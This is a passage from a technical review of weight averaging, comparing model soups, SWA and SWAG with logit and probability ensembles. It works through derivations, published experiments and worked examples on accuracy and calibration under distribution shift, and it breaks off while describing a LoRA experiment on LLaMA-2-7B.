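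Now average over the $n$ networks. The $\Delta_i$ sum to zero, because they are distances from the mean, so the middle term vanishes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i) - f(\bar w) = O(\Delta^2)$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest of the distances. Two of the individual networks differ from each other by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, but the ensemble and the weight average differ only by an amount proportional to $\Delta^2$.

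For example, suppose a logit equals $w^2$ and the two networks have $w = 1.2$ and $w = 0.8$. Their logits are 1.44 and 0.64, which differ by 0.80. The average of the logits is 1.04 and the logit at the average weight is 1.00, so the gap between the ensemble and the weight average is 0.04. If the networks are half as far apart, at 1.1 and 0.9, their logits differ by half as much (0.40), but the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size (0.01).

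Izmailov and colleagues measured how closely the weight average matches the ensemble, using a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. The class probabilities of consecutive fast geometric ensembling (FGE) networks differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference vector, while those of the weight average and the ensemble differed by 0.079. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, while the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

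This is decent evidence that weight averaging and output averaging make similar predictions, but weak evidence that they are equally calibrated. A difference of 0.079 is almost two thirds of the difference between individual networks, so the second-order terms were not negligible. The length of a difference vector doesn't show whether the weight average was more or less confident than the output average. The test images came from the reference distribution. The networks came from a single run, so they were probably closer together than the ingredients of a typical soup.

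### Where the difference in confidence comes from

By the first-order argument, the weight average should match the logit ensemble if $f$ is a logit and the probability ensemble if $f$ is a probability. But these two ensembles can differ a lot, so the weight average cannot always match both. For two models with margins of +4 and −2, the logit ensemble gives a probability of 0.731 and the probability ensemble gives 0.551.

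The explanation is that the difference between the two ensembles is itself second-order. For two classes, let $\bar m$ be the mean of the members' margins and $V$ their variance. Then

$$\text{mean of } \sigma(m_i) \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar m)\, V$$

and $\sigma''$ is negative whenever the margin is positive. So averaging probabilities lowers confidence by an amount that grows with the variance. For margins of 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a drop of 0.011 from 0.731, and the true drop is also 0.011. For +4 and −2, it gives a probability of 0.32 when the true value is 0.551, so the approximation is useless when the models are that far apart.

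Neither a logit ensemble nor a weight average has this extra softening, so to first order they should be about equally well calibrated. Any difference between them must come from curvature, meaning that the logits do not change linearly from one model to the other.

For two models, Wortsman and colleagues derive the difference exactly, with no assumption that the models are close. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be any two models, $\alpha$ the share given to the second, and $z(t)$ the logits at the point $(1-t)\theta_0 + t\theta_1$. Then

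$$z_{\text{ensemble}} - z_{\text{soup}} = \int_0^1 z''(t)\,\min\{(1-\alpha)t,\ \alpha(1-t)\}\,dt$$

The factor multiplying $z''(t)$ is tent-shaped, peaks at $t = \alpha$, and has total area $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, which is 1/8 at the midpoint $\alpha = 1/2$. If the logits are linear along the path, as when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, $z''$ is zero and the soup equals the logit ensemble.

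Whether the weight-averaged model or the logit ensemble is more confident depends on the sign of the margin's curvature along the path between the models. If two models both have a margin of 2 on some input, their logit ensemble has confidence 0.881. The weight-averaged model has confidence 0.953 if the margin rises to 3 halfway along the path, and 0.731 if it falls to 1. The general theory does not predict which of these happens, or whether it happens equally on inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

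Wortsman and colleagues report that model soups don't improve calibration the way ensembles do. Their ensemble baselines average logits, so the gap can't come from the softening that averaging probabilities causes. It must come from the curvature of the logits between the models.

### The soup-ensemble loss formula

Wortsman and colleagues go one step further and relate the curvature to the log loss. Their formula compares a two-model soup with a logit ensemble of the same two models:

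$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y}\bigl[\Delta f_Y(x)\bigr]\right)$$

A positive result means the ensemble has the lower loss. $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean log loss after multiplying all logits by $\beta$, the inverse temperature. $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for class $Y$ on input $x$, and the variance is over classes $Y$ drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities.

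The derivation has four steps. For simplicity, take $\beta = 1$ and a single test example.

1. The soup and the ensemble have slightly different logits. The difference in their losses is approximately the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, multiplied by the difference in logits.
2. If the curvature $z''$ is roughly constant along the path, the integral above becomes $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2} z''$. So the ensemble's loss minus the soup's is about $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}$ times (gradient · $z''$).
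3. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the soup's loss along the path is the sum of two parts. One is (gradient · $z''$), which comes from the curvature of the logits. The other comes from the curvature of the log loss itself, and it equals the variance over classes of the rate at which the logits change.
4. If the logits are not too far from linear, that rate of change is about $\Delta f$, the difference between the two models' logits. Subtracting the variance from the second derivative then leaves (gradient · $z''$), and substituting this into step 2 and reversing the sign gives the formula.

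The first term favors the soup when the loss is convex along the path, like a valley with the two models on its sides, which is the usual explanation for why soups work. But some of this convexity arises only because log loss is convex in the logits, and a logit ensemble benefits from that too. The variance term subtracts this shared part. If the logits are exactly linear along the path, the two terms cancel and the soup and ensemble have the same loss.

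At $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula's leading factor is 0.125. With $\beta = 1$, a loss curvature of 1 and a variance of 2, the formula gives $0.125 \times (-1 + 2) = +0.125$, so the ensemble has the lower loss. With a variance of 0.2 instead, the result is $0.125 \times (-1 + 0.2) = -0.1$, so the soup has the lower loss.

The variance is small if the two models have similar logits or if the soup is confident. With two classes, it equals $p(1-p)D^2$, where $p$ is the soup's confidence and $D$ is the difference between the two models' margins. For $D = 2$, the variance is 0.79 when $p = 0.731$ and 0.07 when $p = 0.982$.

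### What the formula predicts, and how well

Although the formula contains confidence and log loss, in this form it does not predict the difference in raw ECE, because of how Wortsman and colleagues choose $\beta$. For each pair of models, each value of $\alpha$ and each test set, they pick the $\beta$ that gives the soup the lowest log loss on that test set. This amounts to temperature scaling with the test labels, including those of the shifted sets. Before the comparison starts, it has already removed any overconfidence in the soup that a single temperature could correct.

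They did this because they wanted to predict the difference in error, and $\beta$ does not affect the classes that a soup or a logit ensemble predicts. Fitting $\beta$ to the ensemble instead gave very similar results in preliminary experiments. Fixing it at 1 made the error predictions far worse, probably because raw log loss also reflects each model's confidence, which can change a great deal without changing the error.

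To test the formula, they fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet with three learning rates, two levels of data augmentation and two random seeds. From these they formed 21 pairs, six of which combined a fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. They evaluated each pair at steps of 0.1 in $\alpha$, on ImageNet and on the five shifted test sets. For the two lower learning rates, the formula's output correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and usually had the same sign as the difference in loss.

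That result leaves out the models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, $10^{-4}$. Wortsman and colleagues did not expect the approximation to hold for these models because their weights end up far from the pretrained ones, and greedy soups often reject them anyway. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the approximation works best where the soup and the ensemble are already most alike.

The derivation has an implication for confidence that Wortsman and colleagues do not draw. The soup has a lower loss than the ensemble on an example when the path's curvature raises the logit of the true class relative to the others. This makes the soup more confident than the ensemble when the prediction is right and less confident in the wrong answer when it is wrong. A soup can therefore have both lower log loss and higher average confidence than the ensemble, and whether its calibration improves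 depends on how its accuracy changes.

### Features that only one model learned

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) built a small model in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to explain why weight averages are often more accurate than output ensembles under distribution shift. The model also gives a concrete source for the curvature.

In their model, inputs have two kinds of features. Invariant features, such as an animal's shape, always indicate the correct class. Spurious features, such as the background, match the class in the training data, but under shift each one has some probability $p$ of being replaced by a random class's version. For example, cows may stand on grass in the training photographs, while a test photograph shows a dog on grass.

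Each network has two layers. The first, $\Phi$, is a list of zeros and ones that selects which features the network uses and adds them up. The second, $w$, is a linear classifier fitted to the selected features. The network's logits are $w^\top(x\Phi)$, a form that mathematicians call bilinear because it is linear in each layer separately. For two networks $(\bar w, \bar\Phi)$ and $(\tilde w, \tilde\Phi)$, the two kinds of average are

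$$f_{\text{output}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar w^\top x\bar\Phi + \tilde w^\top x\tilde\Phi\bigr), \qquad f_{\text{weight}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}(\bar w + \tilde w)^\top x(\bar\Phi + \tilde\Phi)$$

A feature that only the first network uses counts 1/2 in the output average, because it contributes fully to one network and not at all to the other. In the weight average, the first layer selects it at half strength and the second layer gives it half its normal weight, so it counts $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. A feature that both networks use has full strength in each layer and counts 1 in either average.

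| Feature learned by | Weight in the output average | Weight in the weight average |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both networks | 1 | 1 |

These numbers fit the exact formula for the difference in logits. On the path from the first network to the second, a feature that only the first one uses contributes $(1-t)^2$, which has a constant second derivative of 2. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the formula gives a difference of $2 \times 1/8 = 1/4$, matching the gap between 1/2 and 1/4 in the table.

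A weight average therefore relies more on shared features than an output average does. Lin and colleagues prove that if the two networks share no features, the two averages have the same accuracy under shift. Otherwise, which average is more accurate depends on which features the networks share. In their formula, accuracy increases with a ratio, roughly the average push toward the right class divided by the random variation from spurious features. Take two networks that each learn 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, with $p = 0.9$. If they share three invariant features and no spurious ones, the ratio is 2.2 for the output average and 3.2 for the weight average. If they share five spurious features and no invariant ones, it is 2.0 for the output average and 1.4 for the weight average.

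Lin and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on images of digits with 32 colored patches, each of which was a spurious feature. Averaging two networks' outputs raised accuracy from about 71% to 79% at the mildest shift they tested. This supports their broader claim that combining different spurious features helps, but it does not test the 1/4, because the experiment averaged only outputs. They also show that averaging helps less when one network's logits are much larger than the other's.

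Lin and colleagues use the model to study accuracy and do not use these factors to compare the confidence of weight and output averages, but the factors imply a difference. Suppose each network uses $n$ features, the two share $s$ of them, and on familiar data every feature points to the right class. A single network and the output average both give the right class a logit of $n$ and the others 0. The weight average gives the right class $s + \frac{2(n-s)}{4} = \frac{n+s}{2}$, which is smaller unless the networks share every feature. With three classes, $n = 4$ and $s = 2$, confidence is 0.965 for the output average and 0.909 for the weight average.

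In this model, the weight average is less confident than the average of the logits on familiar data, and multiplying all its logits by one factor would remove the difference. Under shift, one factor is not enough. Suppose the two shared features both point to the same wrong class and the four unshared ones point to the right class. The output average gives both classes a logit of 2, so they are tied. The weight average gives the wrong class 2 and the right class 1, so it predicts the wrong class with confidence 0.67. If instead the shared features point to the right class and the unshared ones all point to the same wrong class, the output average is tied again, while the weight average predicts the right class with confidence 0.67.

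Real networks have many layers, their features overlap, and they use features to different degrees, so the exact fractions should not be taken literally. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model inherit most of their features from it, so $s$ is close to $n$, and the soup and the ensemble should have similar confidence on familiar data.

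## Controlled comparisons of model soups and ensembles

Theory does not predict whether a soup or a logit ensemble of the same models will be more confident, so researchers have to measure it. Wortsman and colleagues did so in one experiment in *Model soups*, which they report in a short paragraph and an appendix figure. Most of their experiments measure accuracy, and these help interpret the calibration result.

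### Soup recipes

A uniform soup is the plain mean of every fine-tuned model. It needs no decisions and no validation data, but one bad ingredient can spoil it. The greedy soup guards against this with labelled examples held out from training. For ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues set aside about 2% of the training images for it. The recipe has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the held-out set and sort the models from best to worst.
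2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Take the next model, average its weights with those of the models already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result. Keep the model if accuracy is at least as high as before, and otherwise drop it for good.
4. Repeat step 3 until every model has had its turn.

Suppose models A, B, C and D have held-out accuracies of 80.0%, 79.6%, 79.5% and 79.0%. A greedy soup starts as A, the most accurate model. Averaging A and B raises accuracy to 80.7%, so B stays. Adding C lowers it to 80.5%, so C is left out. Adding D to A and B raises it to 80.9%, so the final soup averages A, B and D, even though D was the weakest model alone. Because the recipe starts from the best model and keeps only additions that don't lower held-out accuracy, a greedy soup can't be less accurate than that model on the held-out set.

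Wortsman and colleagues also tried a learned soup, which fits a mixing coefficient for each model by gradient descent. One version fits separate coefficients for each layer. Both versions need all the models in memory at once. The learned soup minimizes log loss and fits a temperature along with the coefficients, so unlike the uniform and greedy recipes, it uses the model's predicted probabilities.

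### Accuracy of soups and ensembles

The main comparison, from 2022, used 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. Each copy had its own randomly chosen training settings, such as learning rate, number of epochs and strength of data augmentation. The greedy soup included five of the 72. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and average percent accuracy over the five shifted test sets, with the most accurate method on ImageNet first.

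| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy logit ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Logit ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

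The greedy soup's accuracy is within 0.2 points of the full logit ensemble's on ImageNet and nearly identical to it on the shifted sets. Choosing the ensemble's members greedily raises its accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it on the shifted sets. The uniform soup is less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet but has the highest accuracy in the table on the shifted sets.

The two best single models differ in accuracy by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under distribution shift. Held-out ImageNet accuracy is therefore a weak guide to accuracy under shift, yet it is the only criterion the greedy recipe uses to choose which models to average.

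Larger models show a similar pattern. With the vision model ViT-G/14, the greedy soup and the greedy ensemble had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (90.94% and 90.93%), but the soup was more accurate on the shifted datasets (85.02% against 84.33%). With BASIC-L, a large image-text model, the soup was 0.04 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble on ImageNet and 0.2 points more accurate under shift.

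How a soup compares with an ensemble also depends on the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues drew random pairs from the 72 models. When both models were fine-tuned with small learning rates, the soup and the ensemble had similar but not very high accuracy. With moderate rates, both had high accuracy. With high rates, the ensemble was more accurate than the soup, because error can rise along the straight line between two such models in weight space.

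If accuracy were the only concern, soups would be clearly preferable to ensembles, since they need only one forward pass and are at least as accurate under distribution shift.

### The calibration experiment

Training settings such as label smoothing change a model's calibration by themselves. To keep them out of the comparison, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 with identical settings and different random seeds. They combined the copies into a uniform soup and a logit ensemble, then measured accuracy and ECE with equal-mass bins. (They also ran a version with temperature-scaled members, which bears on recalibration.)

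Both methods raised accuracy. The ensemble also improved ECE, and the soup did not.

Wortsman and colleagues write in the figure caption that soups "do not improve calibration", but in the main text they write only that soups do not "substantially" improve it, which leaves room for a small gain. They plot the ECE values without quoting any in the discussion, and they draw a single conclusion for ImageNet and the shifted sets together. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ensemble has a calibration advantage, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is or how it changes with the shift.

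The result for ensembles is consistent with the benchmark by Roschewitz and colleagues, in which ensembles of fine-tuned models were also better calibrated under distribution shift than their individual members.

### What an unchanged ECE implies about confidence

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. So if a soup is more accurate than its ingredients and has the same ECE, its mean confidence must exceed theirs by about as much as its accuracy does.

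In a separate test, Wortsman and colleagues averaged two CLIP models that differed only in random seed. The models had ImageNet accuracies of 79.32% and 79.16%, and their soup reached 79.78%, about half a point above their mean. The table combines these accuracies with made-up confidences for models that are overconfident in every bin.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
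| Single model, on average | 79.2% | 86.0% | 6.8 |
| Soup, if confidence stays the same | 79.8% | 86.0% | 6.2 |
| Soup, if ECE stays the same | 79.8% | 86.6% | 6.8 |
| Ensemble as accurate as the soup, if confidence falls by 2 points | 79.8% | 84.0% | 4.2 |

The middle rows are hard to tell apart. Averaging two seeds adds so little accuracy on ImageNet that a soup with unchanged confidence would improve its ECE by only 0.6 points, while an ensemble whose confidence falls can improve by several times as much. On the shifted sets, the two-seed soup's accuracy rose more, from 45.1% to 46.5%. With unchanged confidence, its ECE would fall by about 1.4 points, which is still small if the model is overconfident by 10 or 20 points.

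Averaging the weights can change a model's probabilities without changing its ECE. The soup probably became more accurate and slightly more confident. In a hospital that sends doubtful X-rays to a specialist, such a soup would make fewer mistakes than the models it averages, but a stated confidence of 90% would be no more reliable than one from those models. Its Brier score and log loss could well improve, because both also reward accuracy.

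This interpretation assumes that the models are overconfident throughout, since otherwise the ECE can stay the same while the signed gap between confidence and accuracy changes. The members were probably overconfident overall, because the logit ensemble improved their calibration and averaging logits tends to lower confidence when models disagree. Confirming the interpretation would require measuring the signed gap.

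### Limits of seeds-only soups

The experiment covers one architecture, one pretrained model, one fine-tuning task and one recipe. Varying only the seed keeps the comparison clean but makes the soups unlike most in use.

Models that differ only in their seeds are similar to one another. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helps more when there is a larger angle between the directions in which fine-tuning moved them from the pretrained weights. Changing the learning rate or the augmentation produces larger angles than changing only the seed, and mixing augmentations also gives larger accuracy gains. In another test, they fine-tuned three models with weak, medium and strong data augmentation, then combined them into a soup and an ensemble.

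| Learning rate | Test data | Mean of the three models | Soup | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | ImageNet | 78.1 | 80.24 | 80.19 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | Shifted sets | 43.5 | 47.97 | 46.33 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | ImageNet | 78.7 | 80.08 | 80.17 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Shifted sets | 47.1 | 49.75 | 49.36 |

At the higher learning rate, the soup's accuracy on the shifted sets is 4.5 points above the average of its ingredients and 1.6 points above the ensemble's. The two-seed soup is 1.4 points above the average of its ingredients. If the soup and the ensemble were both overconfident at every confidence level and had the same mean confidence, the soup's ECE would be 1.6 points lower. There is no reason to assume equal confidence, and the seeds-only result suggests that the soup would be more confident. But the conclusion that ensembles are better calibrated comes from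 a setting where souping improves accuracy little, and it might not hold where the improvement is larger.

Pretraining also affects the gains from souping and ensembling. With five seeds each, CLIP models gained more from both than models pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger and more varied version of ImageNet.

### Why a greedy soup could go either way

The calibration figure uses a uniform soup, while the main accuracy results use greedy soups. This matters because a greedy soup combines runs with different settings, and some of those settings directly change confidence.

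The 72 models came from a random search in which each run had a 50% chance of using no label smoothing and otherwise used a random smoothing strength between 0 and 0.25. The search set mixup the same way, with a strength of up to 0.9. If the two draws were independent, about 18 of the 72 models trained on labels that neither method had softened.

With smoothing strength $s$ and $K$ classes, the training label gives the true class a probability of

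$$1 - s + \frac{s}{K}$$

With label smoothing of $s = 0.25$ and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the correct class has a target probability of about 0.75. A model that matched these labels perfectly would have a confidence of 0.75 on its training images. If it kept that confidence on test images and got 80% of them right, it would be underconfident by 5 points. Training on unsoftened labels pushes a model's confidence toward 1, which makes overconfidence more likely.

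Both kinds of model can have the same accuracy, so the greedy recipe can't distinguish them. To first order, the soup's logits are the mean of its ingredients' logits, so its confidence should usually fall between theirs. If most of the five chosen models used heavy smoothing, the soup might be underconfident on ImageNet and perhaps close to calibrated on the shifted sets, where accuracy drops. If most of them used none, it might be overconfident on both. The ViT-G soup's 14 ingredients are even more varied, and include models trained with different loss functions and with every form of augmentation in the search.

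Comparing a greedy soup with the best single model can't isolate the effect of averaging on calibration, because the two may have had different amounts of label smoothing. A fairer baseline is a logit ensemble of the same models that the soup kept. The greedy ensemble in the accuracy table selects its own members, which may differ from the soup's, so it can't serve as this baseline.

### Later soups of more diverse models

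Later work has done much more to explain and extend the accuracy gains than to check the calibration result. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work with nearly the same recipes. Their "restricted" selection is the greedy soup under another name. Their main theoretical result splits the expected squared error of an average of $M$ models into four parts:

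$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

Bias is how far the average prediction over many training runs is from the truth. Variance is how much a single run's prediction varies around that average, and covariance is how much the predictions of two runs vary together. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance of the farthest model from the weight average. With a variance of 0.04, a covariance of 0.03 and 20 models, the variance and covariance terms add up to about 0.031, compared with 0.04 for a single model. Less similar models have a lower covariance, so averaging them gives a larger gain.

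An output ensemble has the same formula without the final $\bar\Delta^2$ term. If the prediction is a probability, the squared error is a form of Brier score, so a soup should improve the Brier score about as much as the ensemble does, as long as its ingredients are close together. The $\bar\Delta^2$ term accounts for all differences between the two methods, including the difference in calibration that Wortsman and colleagues found, but the theory only bounds its size.

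The formula also suggests that soups won't help when bias dominates the error, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. Ramé and colleagues argue that bias dominates when the relation between inputs and labels changes, rather than just the inputs. They confirmed this on colored digits, where weight averaging failed when the link between color and label reversed at test time. On such data a soup has little accuracy to gain, so its ECE could improve only if its confidence fell, and the seeds-only experiment gives no sign that soups lower confidence.

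Their experiments fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several kinds of image and tested it on a kind left out of training. In one test, the network was trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects, then tested on artworks. The table shows accuracy in percent for 20 models under three setups.

| Setup | Soup | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting classifier, mild range of settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
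| Different starting classifiers, mild range | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared starting classifier, extreme range | 56.6 | 64.3 |

The soup outperforms the ensemble only when the models share the starting values of their final layer and have similar training settings. Even then, the two are close. Over all five datasets in the benchmark, with the final layer trained first, the uniform soup of 20 models averaged 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2%. Different starting values for the final layer make the ensemble better, because its members disagree more, but make the soup worse.

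This comparison agrees with Wortsman and colleagues on accuracy. It doesn't test their calibration result, because it measures only accuracy and the decomposition leaves the relevant term undetermined. On the artworks, a soup of 60 ordinarily trained models reached 67.7% accuracy, and a soup that also included models trained with a form of mixup and with a method for aligning features across kinds of image reached 69.1%. This makes the calibration question more pressing, because the more varied soup was more accurate but combined models that were likely to differ in confidence.

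### Soups with a small second model

*Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) addresses uncertainty more directly. It pairs a large fine-tuned model with a much smaller "sidekick". The pair predicts from a weighted sum of the two models' logits, with one weight per model, fitted by minimizing log loss on held-out data. A useless sidekick can get a weight of zero. The pair typically needs 10 to 20% more computation than the large model alone, whereas an ensemble of two large models needs twice as much as one.

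They report that adding a sidekick, a small second model, improves both accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates across several training schemes, including soups. The test data included ImageNet-V2 and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The improvement in soups' uncertainty estimates suggests that averaging weights does not capture all the benefits of averaging outputs, which is consistent with the seeds-only result.

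However, it isn't a replication. Zhou and colleagues temperature-scaled every fine-tuned model, so the large models were mostly calibrated on familiar data before the sidekick was added, and ECE had little room to improve. They relied instead on the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 80% confidence to everything and is right 80% of the time has a perfect ECE but scores 50% on this measure, no better than guessing. A soup could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

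Zhou and colleagues describe soups as an "uncertainty-aware" alternative to ordinary fine-tuning. That label reflects the resemblance between soups and ensembles more than it reflects what Wortsman and colleagues measured. They also point out that ensembles of fine-tuned models gain far less than ensembles of models trained from scratch, so a soup probably loses less calibration than the classic ensemble benchmarks suggest.

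### Soups of text models

There is less evidence for text models, and uniform soups are risky for them. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT and T5 language models on four text classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations, often by less than a point. The uniform soup was worse than the best single model in all 20. On a grammaticality judgment task, the largest T5 model scored 61.7 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance, and its uniform soup scored 0. Learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, which probably put some of the models' weights too far apart to average.

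For larger-scale language modelling, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that soups of separately pretrained models performed close to random on benchmarks. In continued pre-training, where an already pretrained model trains further on new text, soups slightly outperformed ensembles. Soups of image models also depend on a shared starting point.

None of these text results measures calibration. A soup at chance-level accuracy could have an ECE near zero if it also became unsure of every answer, or a very high ECE if it stayed confident. Even the successful text soups gained so little accuracy that a change in ECE of more than about a point would have to come mostly from a change in confidence.

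## Averages taken along one training run

Averaging the weights of checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in one fine-tuning run, takes less compute than making a model soup, which needs several runs. Researchers can also average the checkpoints' outputs to form an ensemble, so they can compare averaging weights with averaging outputs without starting a second run.

### Stochastic weight averaging and moving averages

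Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) has three steps:

1. Train or fine-tune a network until it is nearly finished.
2. Keep training with a constant learning rate, or one that repeatedly rises and falls. The rate should be high enough that the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of settling at one point. Save the weights at regular intervals, usually once per epoch (one pass through the training data).
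3. Take the mean of the $T$ saved sets of weights:

$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i$$

By the first-order argument, the resulting network should be about as confident as a logit ensemble of the checkpoints.

An exponential moving average (EMA) updates the average after every training step and gives recent weights more influence:

$$\bar w_t = \beta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t$$

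In an EMA with $\beta = 0.999$, a common choice, the last 1,000 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. If one parameter takes the values 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, SWA gives 1.0. An EMA that starts at 1.2 with $\beta = 0.5$ moves to 1.0, then 1.1, then 0.95, because the latest value counts most. An EMA doesn't need a separate averaging phase, but the first-order argument still applies, with a weighted mean in place of a plain one. The experiments below all use SWA, so they provide only indirect evidence about the calibration of EMAs.

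### SWAG

SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) uses the same checkpoints to describe a whole region of good weights. It treats them as draws from a Gaussian distribution centered on the SWA mean. An exact description would record how every pair of parameters varies together, which is impossible for large networks, so SWAG keeps two approximations. One is the variance of each parameter on its own:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i^2 - w_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\Bigr)$$

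The other is a matrix $D$ whose columns are the last $K$ checkpoints' differences from the mean, which shows some of the directions in which parameters move together. SWAG then draws new weights from

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(w_{\mathrm{SWA}},\ \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} + \frac{1}{K-1}DD^\top\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

The factor of 1/2 corrects for both terms including each parameter's variance. For the parameter above, with all four values in $D$, the terms are 0.040 and 0.053. Half their sum is 0.047, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the distance of 0.2 between each value and the mean.

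At test time, SWAG draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each set, and averages the predicted probabilities. Published experiments use 15 to 200 draws. SWAG is therefore an output ensemble built from one training run, and it needs one forward pass per draw.

SWAG samples networks around the mean weights that SWA uses and averages their predictions. If SWA is better calibrated than an ordinary checkpoint, the improvement comes from the mean weights. If only SWAG is better calibrated, the improvement comes from sampling and averaging the predictions. Comparing the two methods can't separate the effect of averaging the predictions from that of sampling, because the random noise may itself make each sampled network less confident.

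### Natural language inference

Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, made this comparison on a language task. Using five random seeds, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text model, to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

Talman and colleagues used three datasets and created a distribution shift by training on one and testing on another. SNLI has 570,000 sentence pairs that start from photo captions, and MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. SICK, which they used only for testing, has 9,840 examples built by rules to test logical constructions such as negation.

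The evaluation compared the model's probabilities with the labels that five people had given each SNLI and MNLI test pair, which often differed. It did not report ECE. If a share $h_k$ of the annotators chose label $k$ and the model gives it probability $p_k$, the score is the cross entropy $-\sum_k h_k \log p_k$, where lower is better. Suppose three annotators choose "implies" and two choose "neither". A model that gives "implies" a probability of 0.98 and "neither" 0.01 scores 1.85, while one that gives them 0.60 and 0.39 scores 0.68, although both predict the same label.

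| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: baseline | SWA | SWAG | Cross entropy: baseline | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| MNLI | MNLI, same genres | 86.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MNLI | MNLI, new genres | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| SNLI | MNLI, same genres | 77.3 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
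| MNLI | SNLI | 82.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| SNLI | SICK | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| MNLI | SICK | 56.6 | 56.2 | 56.5 | – | – | – |

SWA accounted for nearly all the accuracy gain. SWAG then lowered the cross entropy further with almost no change in accuracy, so its extra gain must come mostly from better probabilities. Neither method helped on SICK.

The baseline scored 1.13 when it moved from SNLI to MNLI. This is worse than the 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) that a model would score if it ignored its input and gave each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. The baseline was right on 77% of the pairs, so its wrong answers must have been very confident. SWA removed most of that excess confidence, more than its 2.4 extra points of accuracy would be likely to remove alone.

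This is encouraging evidence for SWA, but it isn't a measurement of calibration. The cross entropy is the average log loss over the five annotators' labels, so it depends on accuracy as well as on how suitable the model's confidence is. It is also lower when a model reproduces the disagreement between annotators, while ECE compares confidence with a single correct label.

### Low-rank adapters of a language model

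Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) tested SWA and SWAG on LLaMA-2-7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model with rank-8 low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. This makes SWAG practical, because it has to estimate a distribution over the LoRA parameters rather than all 7 billion model parameters.

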